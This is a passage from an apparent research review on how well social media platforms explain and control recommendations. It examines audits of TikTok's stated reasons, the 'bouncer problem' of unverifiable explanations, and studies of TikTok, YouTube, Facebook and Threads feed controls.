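The explanation Ana saw could be false without being a lie. iPhone in Canada's *TikTok Details How it Recommends Videos For You* gives TikTok's 2022 list of reasons, which groups watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching under "user interactions". Perhaps the system recorded only that some interaction had contributed, and a template then filled in the wrong one. In that case, Ana's watching could have led to the recommendation even though the panel named her comments as the reason.

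The comments may also have been real but made by other people. If people who watched the same videos as Ana had commented on cooking videos, a collaborative filtering system might have relied on those comments, and the word "You" would be the mistake. Or TikTok might have chosen the sentence independently of the recommendation.

An experiment could help separate these possibilities. A researcher would run three groups of accounts: one that skips every video immediately, one that watches cooking videos to the end, and one that watches them to the end and also comments.

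| Where "You commented on similar videos" appears | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Equally often on all three kinds of account | TikTok adds the sentence regardless of behaviour |
| On accounts that watch and accounts that comment, but not on those that skip | A template treats all interactions as comments |
| Mostly on accounts that comment, and occasionally on the others | The template works, but the records contain errors |
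| On accounts that watch, but only for videos whose viewers comment a lot | The system uses other people's comments |

Auditors with access to the company could get an answer sooner by asking an engineer which recorded event produces the sentence. Such interviews would be useful here, although Solarova and colleagues consider conventional auditing, which includes them, insufficient on its own.

The cause matters for deciding what TikTok should fix and whether it deserves blame, but it matters less to the user, who sees only the sentence. Ana might stop commenting to try to change her feed, or wonder whether somebody else has been using her account.

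TikTok may since have loosened its wording. An undated copy of a TikTok help page includes a reason that begins "You commented on, liked, shared, or watch…". If the app now uses this wording, the reason would be true for the silent account, because any account that has watched a similar video satisfies it, but it would be so general that it fits nearly everyone. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* used measures from Mousavi and colleagues but did not retest the explanations. In July 2025, Wengeler and colleagues still cited the 2024 result as evidence that TikTok's explanations were incorrect.

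### The bouncer problem

A platform that wanted to deceive people would probably give believable reasons for its decisions. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) studied how hard it would be to catch such a platform. They compare the platform to a bouncer who refuses people entry to a club for a reason he can't admit and gives them a false one.

Suppose a club's bouncer secretly refuses everyone aged 60 or over. He turns away a woman of 62 and tells her that the club doesn't allow white shoes. She can check that her shoes are white and that he has refused her. Both facts fit his explanation, so she can't tell that it is false.

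| Guest | Shoes | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | White | 62 | Refused, "because of your white shoes" |
| Second | White | 49 | Admitted |

Suppose a bouncer turns a guest away and says it is because of her white shoes. If she sees him admit another guest in white shoes, she knows that the shoes were not a sufficient reason for refusing her. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such guests an incoherent pair, because the bouncer treated them differently even though they are alike in every feature he is willing to mention. The pair shows that something else affected the decision, though not necessarily what it was.

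Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a user can never tell from a single explanation whether a service is lying about its reasons. After making its real decision, the service can find a rule that uses only acceptable features and leads to the same decision for that user, then present that rule as the reason. Such rules are easy to find. Suppose a nightclub bouncer decides whom to admit, and the only acceptable features are whether a guest wears white shoes and whether the guest arrives late. There are four kinds of guest, and a rule admits or refuses each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Half of them refuse a late guest in white shoes, so the bouncer can cite any of those eight to justify refusing that guest. The proportion is one half however many features there are.

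A service that makes decisions on hidden grounds must have at least one incoherent pair, but finding one may take many tests. Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks to classify bank customers as good or bad credit risks, and treated four features, including age and sex, as hidden. When they replaced all four values with another customer's, the decision changed only 4.25% of the time. If the tests are independent, a 99% chance of finding a changed decision requires 107 of them, since (1 − 0.0425)¹⁰⁷ is just under 0.01. Le Merrer and Trédan give a more cautious figure of 160 tests, and 2,555 for a feature that combined sex and marital status.

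Few users would make that many attempts, and a platform can stop those who try. Andreou and colleagues found that Facebook usually stopped supplying ad explanations for a while after about ten requests in an hour. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their observations, or that researchers develop cryptographic methods that could let a service prove its explanation was genuine.

The test does not transfer directly to feeds. A bouncer either admits a guest or refuses, but a platform that recommends a cooking video to Ana can also recommend a football video. Chance also has a larger effect on feeds. In the 2025 study, two new accounts that behaved identically at the same time received videos whose hashtags overlapped by only 10% on average. If Ana gets a video and her neighbour with the same history doesn't, that proves very little. An auditor would need to compare how often large groups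 of accounts with the same history receive such videos.

Le Merrer and Trédan assume that a deceiver gives only reasons that are true of the person, because the person can check them. TikTok's explanation failed even that check, because it said an account had commented when it had not. This makes carelessness more likely than deception. A user could have caught the error by remembering what they had done, but they could not catch a false reason that way if it cited something true about them.

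### Whether audits expire

Platforms can reply that an audit from 2018 or 2024 no longer describes their systems. A team at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies found some support for this in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. In January and February 2025, they tried to reproduce earlier studies of what influences TikTok's recommendations. The work took about nine person-months. Some of the original code was incomplete or missing, and the feed had changed, with ads now making up about one item in four and livestreams about one in 20.

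The team ran accounts in pairs. Both accounts in a pair scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, but one also followed creators, liked videos or watched some videos for longer. In 2025, watching videos for longer had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas the earlier studies had found that following creators did.

This is not good evidence that findings expire, because TikTok did not register everything the accounts did. When the team requested the accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing history was almost exactly right, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, whereas actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Following may therefore have seemed to have little effect because TikTok ignored it on the website. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, which found a strong effect, drew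 partly on data from real users. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, a summary for general readers, reports the change without this caveat. Kaplan and colleagues designed their audit for the mobile app, which should reduce the problem.

The measured differences were also small. Accounts that watched some videos for longer became only one or two percentage points less similar to their partners during the test, and most comparisons involved a single pair of accounts. The team warns that a different measure of similarity can lead to completely different findings.

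The missing likes could also mislead an audit of explanations. Suppose an auditor's account likes 50 cooking videos on the website and TikTok's explanations never mention the likes. The auditor might call the explanations incomplete, although TikTok had no record of the likes. Requesting the account's data would prevent this mistake. The finding about comments doesn't have this weakness, because the account made no comments that TikTok could have failed to record.

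That finding is also easier to update than a study of which actions matter most. The auditor doesn't have to estimate effects or find a matching account, and the method still works if the ranking system changes. One account that never comments is enough to check whether the false reason still appears. The 34% has probably changed since 2024. But even if TikTok has since corrected the feature, the audit showed that it released explanations for its recommendations without making sure the reasons were true of the account receiving them.

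The KInIT team recommends repeating audits over time, applying the same method to several platforms and making scripted accounts behave more like people. Srba, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms*, propose reducing the manual work to make this practical for regulators and researchers. To audit the reasons platforms give, it could be enough to check a few accounts every month and after every change of wording.

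### What a count of reasons is worth

Guo and Wei classed 41% of their 210 cues, or about 86, as giving reasons. Without a test of accuracy, any number of these reasons could be false, so comparing services by this count can be misleading.

Suppose two services each recommend 100 videos.

| | Videos with a reason | Share of reasons that are true | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
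| Service A | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| Service B | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |

Service A scores well above service B if we count every reason, although B gives its users more true reasons and far fewer false ones. Subtracting the false reasons from the true ones would give A a score of 0 and B a score of 40. This assumes that a false reason does as much harm as a true one does good, which is a guess, but ignoring false reasons is harder to defend. Andreou and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment at a copying machine in which people trusted empty explanations almost as much as meaningful ones. If the same is true of feeds, users won't discount the false reasons on their own.

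Researchers who record cues could set up, for each type of reason, an account for which it should be false, such as one that has never commented, never searched or never followed anyone, and see whether the reason still appears. Passing this test would not prove that a reason is true, because a false reason would also pass if the platform showed it only to accounts it plausibly fit. But the test takes little effort and would have caught TikTok's mistake.

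## Do the controls do what they say?

Suppose Ana is tired of cooking videos on TikTok. A "Not interested" button helps her only if TikTok offers one, she finds it, pressing it changes her feed, and the change lasts. If cooking videos keep appearing, she can't easily tell why. TikTok may have ignored her request, or the button may have worked until she watched another cooking video.

### Finding the button

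In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) showed American adults screenshots of four YouTube controls and asked whether they already knew about them. They kept the answers of the 274 people who passed the attention checks and weighted those answers to match adult YouTube users in the United States by age and gender.

| Control | Knew about it | Had used it on unwanted recommendations | Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) |
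|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The figures for use cover only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come from those who had used it. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" have the same interaction depth because they are in the same three-dot menu, so a tap count would not have predicted that far more people knew about the first.

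Moving a control closer to the video seems to increase its use. In 2022, Mozilla tested this with a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every YouTube recommendation. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that people with the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people without it. Individuals varied so much that this difference could have been due to chance. Among participants who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and that difference was statistically significant. The participants were volunteers who had installed a tool for studying YouTube's recommendations, so other people would probably give feedback less often, with or without the extra button.

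### Accounts with the same past on TikTok

To find out what TikTok's "Not Interested" button does, Kaplan and colleagues used software to swipe and tap through the mobile app on simulated Android phones. They identified each video by intercepting the data passing between the app and TikTok's servers rather than by pressing "Share" to collect its link, because TikTok might have treated sharing as a sign of interest.

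The researchers also used the intercepted data to clone accounts. They took the messages in which the app had reported one account's viewing, rewrote them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them to TikTok. In a check, four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos received statistically the same share of such videos as the original, and a far larger share than three accounts with no history.

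The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic and three phases of 200 videos in each run. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. ChatGPT judged whether each video was on the topic from its caption, hashtags and similar text. It rarely counted an unrelated video as on the topic, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true cooking figures are probably a little higher.

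TikTok adapted quickly. Cooking and sports betting each came to make up 44.5% of the 200 videos, and fitness came to make up 38%. For an account that skipped everything, 8.5% of the videos were about cooking, 1.5% about fitness and 1.5% about betting.

In the second phase, clones of these accounts signalled that they had lost interest, either by skipping every video or by watching the videos on the topic and then marking each one "Not Interested". In a preliminary experiment limited to cooking, the researchers also had two clones keep watching as before. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped (about half as much), and 4.75% for those that used the button (84% less).

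TikTok's "Not Interested" button reduced cooking videos to a level the researchers could not distinguish from that of an account with no history. This suggests that the button undid the personalisation rather than blocking the topic. Someone who marks every recipe "Not Interested" might still get about ten in 200 videos, because TikTok shows cooking to people who have never asked for it.

In the 15 full runs, the researchers compared the button with skipping, and in the third phase they tested whether the topic came back.

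| Topic | Button reduced the topic more than skipping | Topic came back after skipping | Topic came back after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

In the other five runs, skipping worked about as well as pressing "Not Interested." The button is therefore usually worth pressing, but a user who tries it once and sees no advantage over skipping may be right.

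### What "coming back" means

The paper's abstract states that the topic dominated many accounts' feeds again once they stopped indicating disinterest. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* similarly reports that videos could reappear within minutes of an account stopping pressing the button. Both leave out the important detail that the accounts that stopped signalling also watched every video on the topic, as they had in the first phase. Kaplan and colleagues did not test an account that presses the button for a while and then just scrolls past such videos.

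The finding therefore applies to people who return to a subject. This is realistic, because someone trying to give up betting may well watch a betting video in a weak moment. Kaplan and colleagues call the effect a "relapse", and such a person would benefit if TikTok still took the earlier presses into account. In 10 of the 15 runs, the account that had used the button did not get significantly more of the topic than its partner, which was still pressing it. After skipping, the same was true in only four runs.

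"Not significantly more" can still include a noticeable increase. The researchers compared two accounts with 200 videos each and required 99% confidence. If the account where the button was still being pressed received 10 videos on the topic, the other would have needed about 25 for the difference to be significant. The researchers would have recorded 20 in the table as no relapse, although a user would see twice as many of the videos.

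The test also wrongly treats the 200 videos as independent draws. A recommender system reacts to each video an account watches, so one betting video early in a session can lead to several more. This makes differences between single accounts less certain than the confidence level implies, and may partly explain why runs with identical instructions ended differently. The repetition across runs is better evidence than any single comparison.

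Kaplan and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to people. Each account had one interest, never liked or shared anything, and marked every relevant video. The accounts did not replace cooking with a new interest, whereas a person might discover gardening videos and so push the recipes out faster.

### Facebook's "See less"

Facebook has a comparable control for advertising, which lets users choose "See less" for a topic such as parenting in their ad preferences. In its help text, Facebook tells them that "you won't get as many ads about that topic", though they may still see some, and that advertisers can no longer target them based on an interest in it. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested the control with real users in early 2024.

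The researchers recruited 201 people and assigned 110 to the topic of parenting and 91 to body weight control. Both topics can distress people, for example after a miscarriage or an eating disorder. Participants shared ads from their Facebook feeds in three rounds about a week apart, eight ads in the first round and seven in each of the others. At the start of the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half of each group to mark "See less" for their topic. 74 people did so, 46 for parenting and 28 for weight control.

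The researchers scored each ad 1 if it was about the topic, 0.5 if it was somewhat related and 0 if it was unrelated. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| Round | Parenting, no action | Parenting, "See less" | Weight control, no action | Weight control, "See less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.0% | 16.3% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Same week | 12.3% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| A week later | 19.1% | 13.9% | 16.1% | 11.4% |

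Ads about weight control increased in both groups, partly because of how the study was run. Most participants had seen no ads on their topic in the first round, so the researchers asked them to visit relevant advertisers' websites, such as Pampers or WeightWatchers. This was meant to imitate people who keep browsing such sites after choosing "See less".

Castleman and Korolova found no statistically significant difference between people who chose "See less" and those who took no action (p = 0.229 for parenting and 0.129 for weight control), and they call the control ineffective. But the average differences were in the intended direction on both topics. From the first round to the last, parenting ads rose by 6.1 percentage points among people who took no action and fell by 2.4 points among those who chose "See less", a gap of 8.5 points. For weight control, the gap was 5.6 points.

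The study was probably too small to detect effects of this size. With seven or eight ads per person in each round, one nappy ad more or less changes someone's share by about 13 points. Suppose 14% of ads are about parenting and every ad scores either 0 or 1. Chance alone would then give the change in one person's share a standard deviation of

√(0.14 × 0.86 × (1/8 + 1/7)) = 0.18

Comparing 46 people with the other 64 gives a standard error of 0.18 × √(1/46 + 1/64), or about 3.5 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the researchers' 10% significance level, the true effect would have to be about 2.5 times that, or 8.6 points. The control would therefore have had to remove roughly 60% of parenting ads. This is a rough estimate, and differences between people would make an effect even harder to detect.

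People still saw parenting and weight-control ads a week after asking for fewer, so the control does not reliably remove a topic. The results do not show whether it removes a third of those ads or none. Castleman and Korolova acknowledge that they collected few ads from each person because they chose to spend their budget on more participants.

They also report that the control worked less well for women aged 25 to 45, the group Facebook would most likely associate with parenting. Among people who had chosen "See less", parenting ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for these women and fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. But this comparison leaves out the people who took no action. A general rise in parenting ads for women of this age that month would produce the same pattern, even if the control worked equally well for everybody. There was no such difference for ads about weight control.

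### Controls built for categories

Castleman and Korolova suspect that "See less" has not kept up with changes in Meta's ad targeting. An advertiser selling prams used to choose an audience by ticking an interest such as parenting, and "See less" could remove a user from that audience. With Meta's newer Advantage+ tools, the advertiser can instead let a model look for likely buyers using past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar people. If the advertiser does this without selecting "parenting", there is no parenting audience for "See less" to remove the user from.

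The researchers looked for signs of this in the "Why am I seeing this ad?" panels, reasoning that an ad for a local clinic or a neighbourhood event should have a local reason. But for 67% of local ads, the panel listed only generic criteria, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. The panel mentioned an interest for another 17% and an activity, such as visiting the advertiser's website, for 16%. Most ads on topics people had asked to see less of also had generic explanations, which didn't show users what else they might switch off.

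These panels fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. Meta doesn't disclose which ads use Advantage+, so the researchers couldn't compare ads that did with ads that didn't. The panels may also have left out a location the advertiser had chosen. Andreou and colleagues showed in 2018, well before these tools existed, that Facebook's panel often listed only one of an advertiser's criteria. The study also covers only early 2024, so it contains no evidence that "See less" worked any better when advertisers picked their audiences by hand.

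Buying ads would provide a better test. A researcher could recruit participants, have a random half choose "See less", and then run the same pram ad twice, once aimed at people interested in parenting and once with Meta choosing the audience. If the hypothesis is right, "See less" should stop the first ad but make little difference to the second.

In that case, Facebook could keep its promise that advertisers can't target someone by interest, even if the person's ads hardly changed. The other promise, that users won't get as many ads on the topic, could mean fewer than before or fewer than they would otherwise have received. People who chose "See less" for weight control got three times as many such ads as before, which breaks the promise in the first sense. They still got fewer than people who had done nothing, so it may hold in the second.

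### Two opposite answers about YouTube

One study found that YouTube's "Not interested" option removed most unwanted recommendations, but another found that it removed hardly any. Liu and colleagues ran scripted accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos from channels on one topic (the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right), then used one method up to 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the first ten recommendations on the homepage before and after.

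| Method | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Not interested | −88% |
| Delete from watch history | −77% |
| Don't recommend channel | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% |
| Dislike recommended videos | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

"Not interested" reduced antitheism content from 42% of the homepage to 2%. It was least effective against political-left content, which fell from 28% to 10%. Each percentage comes from five accounts and 50 recommendations, so small differences between methods mean little. But the advantage of "Not interested" over just refreshing the page is much too large to be an accident.

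Mozilla had finished a study of the same buttons two months earlier. Its extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, pressing "Stop Recommending" made the extension send YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel", a deletion from the watch history or, in the control group, nothing. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 of the 22,722 participants rejected at least one video, for a total of 30,314 rejected videos.

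Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. It called a pair a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar, such as two compilations of frightening film scenes. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs. Tubefilter (2022) reports bad recommendation rates of 39% in the control group, 35% each for "Dislike" and "Not interested", 28% for deleting from the history and 22% for "Don't recommend channel". Tubefilter describes these as percentages of participants, but Mozilla was counting pairs. Mozilla calculates in *Does this button work?* that "Not interested" prevented 11% of bad recommendations and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

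YouTube objected that Mozilla's report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work", according to InfoDocket's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022). Whether or not that objection is right, the two studies differ enough in design that both results could be correct.

| | Liu and colleagues | Mozilla |
|---|---|---|
| Who pressed | Scripted accounts | Volunteers |
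| How often | Up to 40 times in a few hours, always on one topic | About five times per person over as much as seven months, on any topic |
| Viewing afterwards | Nothing more on the topic | Whatever the person liked |
| Where | Homepage | Homepage and the list beside a video |
| What counted | Share of recommendations on the topic | Share of pairs in which the new video resembled a rejected one |
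| Compared with | The same accounts before pressing | People whose button sent nothing |

The number of presses could explain much of the gap. Suppose each press of "Not interested" removes 5% of what remains of a topic. After 40 presses, 0.95⁴⁰ = 13% would be left, a reduction of 87%. After two presses, 90% would be left, a reduction of 10%. These reductions are almost exactly the two published results. The 5% is invented and the real relationship is surely less regular, but a button with a weak effect can still remove most of a topic from a homepage if someone presses it often enough.

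*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports data from 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. The users watched more than 7,000 videos each on average, but only about 29% gave negative feedback on even one.

People also keep watching videos, and what they watch can counteract the controls. A participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) noticed that finishing one long video influenced her feed so strongly that she had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to offset it. The scripted accounts never sent such conflicting signals. Mozilla concedes that what its volunteers watched after rejecting a video may have justified some of the similar recommendations. Random assignment makes the groups comparable in this respect, but it can't show what the button would have done for someone who avoided the topic.

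In the list of suggestions beside a playing video, Liu and colleagues found no significant effect for any method, and Mozilla found that the controls worked less well than on the homepage. Both teams suggest that the playing video affects these suggestions more than earlier feedback does. Mozilla's overall figures include this list, so they should be lower than figures for the homepage alone.

Mozilla's way of choosing pairs also made the buttons look less effective than they were. Mozilla estimated with a similarity model that only about 2.3% of pairs in the control group were bad recommendations. Reviewing random pairs would have wasted most of the assistants' time, so Mozilla mainly gave them pairs that were much more likely to be bad. Suppose 23 of every 1,000 pairs in the control group are bad and a button reduces this to 10, a fall of 57%. If the assistants see all the bad pairs but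 only one in 27 of the harmless ones, they will find rates of 39% and 21%, a fall of only 45%.

Mozilla wrote that comparisons between its groups remained valid despite the selection. That is true for the ranking of the buttons, but not for the percentage of bad recommendations each one prevented. If the selection worked roughly as in this example, "Don't recommend channel" prevented a little over half of bad recommendations, and Mozilla's headline claim that every control prevented less than half would be wrong. The figure for "Not interested" would rise only from 11% to about 16%, so the selection explains little of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues.

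The buttons also ranked differently across the studies. "Not interested" worked best for the scripted accounts and worst for Mozilla's volunteers, who did better with "Don't recommend channel". Perhaps blocking a channel takes effect at the first press, whereas "Not interested" only slightly changes an estimate. In the scripted accounts, blocked channels almost disappeared from the homepage, and nearly all of what remained came from other channels on the same topic. Mozilla found that recommendations from a rejected video's channel fell from 0.4% to 0.1% but did not stop. People in the survey by Liu and colleagues also rated "Don't recommend channel" higher, which fits the experience of someone who presses a few times and moves on.

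For a YouTube user with ordinary patience, Mozilla's result is probably the better guide. Liu and colleagues' result is more useful to someone determined to remove a topic, who would need to press "Not interested" on every video about it and stop watching such videos. Both studies describe YouTube in 2022, and the company may have since changed how it weighs these signals.

### Sliders and typed requests

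Platforms have recently added controls that let people ask for a topic without waiting for an unwanted post. TikTok's Manage Topics page lets people adjust how often they see each of more than ten categories, including sports and food. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced a test of a similar setting for AI-generated videos. Instagram's Your Algorithm page is another of these controls.

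Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets people describe what they want in their feeds. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and Threads adjusts the feed for three days. Others can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Users can review and remove their requests in the settings, according to Engadget's *Meta turned Threads algorithm complaints into an official feature*. Having to post in public will put some people off, since they may not want to discuss the subjects they most want to avoid. For example, a person recovering from an eating disorder would have to ask publicly for fewer posts about dieting.

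Independent evidence on these newer controls is still scarce. Kaplan and colleagues tested "Not Interested" but not the sliders, and neither TikTok's announcement nor Meta's contains any measurements. A trial now under way, *Curating your Feed* (Gauthier, 2026), may help. The registered plan is to recruit 1,000 to 5,000 American Instagram users aged 18 to 35 and show a random half how to use two of the app's built-in tools, which the public registration doesn't name. About six weeks later, the researchers will compare the two groups' well-being, political attitudes and the content they see. The trial is due to end in December 2027.

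Gauthier's team can encourage people to use the tools but can't make them, so it will report two effects. The first is the difference between everyone it encouraged and everyone it didn't. The second is the estimated effect of the tools on people who used them because they were encouraged. For example, if the encouragement gets an extra 40% of people to use the tools and unwanted posts fall by 2 percentage points across the whole group, the estimated effect on those people is a fall of 2 / 0.4 = 5 points. The second estimate is valid only if the encouragement changes the result solely by getting people to use the tools. Someone who learns about the tools might also start scrolling past unwanted posts faster, and the estimate would wrongly include that as an effect of the tools.

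The trial can show whether people benefit from learning about the tools, but cloned accounts would better isolate the effect of a single slider. An auditor could give several TikTok accounts the same history of cooking videos, turn the food slider down on half of them, and skip every recipe on all of them. The same method would work for typed requests on Threads if someone could adapt it, but the auditor would need to keep recording after the third day to see whether the feed returns to its earlier state.

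Even if Threads works as intended, a request for basketball during the play-offs could affect a feed for much longer than three days. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports that Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said engaging with lots of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. Hayes also said that posts shown because of a request would carry text saying so. An auditor could check that text against the request, which makes it easier to verify than most stated reasons. A request for less of something can't produce such a label, because it works by keeping posts out of the feed.

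PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta has not disclosed how it weighs these requests against other signals or what happens when two requests conflict. The ranking system may treat "no more football" as one input among thousands, even though typing it feels like giving an order.

### Wording that would be true

Most controls in Guo and Wei's collection had no consequence statement. A statement that fits the evidence can be written for the controls in these studies.

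| Control | A statement that fits the evidence |
|---|---|
| TikTok, "Not Interested" | "You'll usually see fewer videos like this, but some will still appear. If you start watching them again, more may return." |
| Facebook, "See less" | "Advertisers can't select you for an interest in this topic. You may still get ads about it, for example after visiting a shop's website." |
| YouTube, "Not interested" | "Pressing this once has a small effect. Pressing it on many similar videos can clear most of them from your homepage, but not from the list beside a video." |
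| YouTube, "Don't recommend channel" | "You'll rarely see this channel in your recommendations. Similar channels can still appear." |
| Threads, "Dear Algo" | "We'll adjust your feed for three days. If you engage with the posts we show you, the effect may last longer." |
| TikTok, less AI-generated content | "We'll show you less of the content we recognise as AI-generated. We won't remove it all." |

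The Facebook line relies on the company's promise about interests, which Castleman and Korolova did not test separately. The lines for Threads and for TikTok's AI setting rest mainly on the companies' announcements, so an audit might require changes to them. The word "recognise" matters in the TikTok line because a setting that depends on labels would miss unlabelled content, and AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* found that 55% of the AI content it studied had no label.

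Several of these statements have to mention the user's behaviour. The effect of "Not Interested" on TikTok depends on what the person watches next, so no fixed promise about the feed could be true for everyone. A platform could instead make a promise about its own conduct, for example that it will remember a press of the button for 90 days even if the person watches a similar video. Users could rely on that promise, and an auditor could test it with cloned accounts.

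Vague wording is a risk with controls, as it is with stated reasons. Facebook warns in its help text that some ads on a topic may still appear, which is compatible with almost any result. When Castleman and Korolova used "See less", Facebook told them they would see fewer such ads "soon". A number would be more informative, and the companies are well placed to provide one. Facebook could disable "See less" for a small random share of the people who choose it, count the parenting ads that both groups receive over the next month, and show the difference next to the button. It would have to tell users that it runs such tests, and repeat the count whenever it changed how it selects ads.

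## Do people notice cues, understand them and act on them?

A truthful consequence statement doesn't help someone who never opens the menu where it appears, or who misunderstands it. Researchers have studied both problems mostly with surveys and short experiments.

### What users find in their own feeds

In an online survey, Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues collected screenshots and descriptions of cues from 515 American adults who use social media. Most of the cues referred to the user's own behaviour, the behaviour of other people in their network, or sponsorship. In open-ended answers, participants criticised the platforms' algorithms and called for more transparency, which suggests that they found the existing cues insufficient.

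This collection differs from Guo and Wei's partly because of the method. Guo and Wei searched for cues, whereas users mostly send what is easy to see, and they have more chances to see a cue that appears often. Suppose an app puts a "Sponsored" label on every fifth post and a "Why you're seeing this" entry in every post's menu. A researcher records one of each. A user who scrolls through 50 posts passes ten "Sponsored" labels but sees the other cue only after opening a menu. Screenshots from 500 such users would mostly show "Sponsored" labels.

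The users' screenshots are closer to everyday experience and cover hundreds of accounts instead of a few. But the researchers can't tell why a screenshot is missing. The platform may have shown no cue, the person may have overlooked it, or they may have seen "Suggested for you" and not thought of it as information about an algorithm. Asking for screenshots also makes people look harder than usual, so the survey probably overstates what they would normally notice.

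A researcher could tell these possibilities apart by checking the participant's phone afterwards. If Ana submits two cues and the researcher then finds nine in the same feed and its menus, Ana either missed the other seven or didn't recognise them as cues.

### Looking for a setting

For *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) asked 75 people online whether Facebook had each of 35 settings, of which 24 were real and 11 invented. The average participant got 23 right, one fewer than someone would have got by answering "I think it exists" every time. On a measure that corrects for this, 51% of participants did no better than chance. Many did not believe that Facebook had settings for ad personalisation, although it did. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident in their answers, but not more accurate.

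The researchers then watched 36 people look for six settings on their own Facebook accounts. All 35 whose sessions they could analyse looked in at least one wrong place. When the task was to turn off ads based on their profile information, nine people chose something that did not do this. Four of them turned off ads based on data from "partners", Facebook's term for other companies that gave it information. When the task was to find the setting for permanently deleting an account, ten people chose the one for deactivating it. Two refused to attempt a task because they were sure Facebook would never offer such a setting.

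Wording can matter as much as the number of clicks. Facebook redesigned its notification settings during the study, and the time people took to find the switch for message sounds rose from 34 seconds to 73. The new page listed sounds under "Browser", where few people thought to look. Birthday notifications had their own heading in both versions, and the time for that task did not change significantly. People were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and most of those with the old page took part earlier, but the birthday result makes it less likely that the group with the new page was just slower.

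In the last part of the study, the researchers showed each person the feed settings and asked whether they wanted to change anything, and 33 of the 35 did. About 80% changed something on the ad preferences page, although only about 35% had previously changed a setting found only there. This suggests that many people had left these settings alone because they didn't know about them. Some may also have made changes to please the researcher beside them, and some acted on a misunderstanding. Eight people thought that switching off personalisation or removing interests or advertisers would reduce the number of ads.

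The tour also showed how poorly people remember using controls. One participant found their mother on the list of people they had unfollowed and supposed it was a mistake. Surveys that ask about past use, including the one on YouTube's buttons, therefore measure it only roughly.

### Some explanation, then more

Platforms may worry that explaining a decision will only give people more to object to. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested this with grades. It describes a university class in which students discovered that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but they were upset again when the instructor published the original and corrected grades.

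Kizilcec tested three messages about grades in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm corrected for harsh, lenient or careless graders. He randomly assigned 103 learners to one of the messages. The first said only that the grade was the one they had received from their peers. The second explained the correction, and the third also showed the individual peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

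Each learner had also graded their own essay. Kizilcec counted a learner as disappointed if their own grade was more than two points above the one they received. He measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6 by averaging four answers about how well learners understood the grading, how fair and how accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers.

| Message | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among the others |
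|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system most when they got an explanation without the underlying numbers. Kizilcec suggests that the numbers either confused people or turned their attention back to the result they disliked.

The published effect sizes imply that only about 20 disappointed learners received the first message and 15 received the third. If about half of the second group were disappointed too, the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.4, so it could be due to chance. The fall from 3.72 to 2.77 is less likely to be. The gap between the two columns closed partly because the other learners trusted the system less when they got the explanation.

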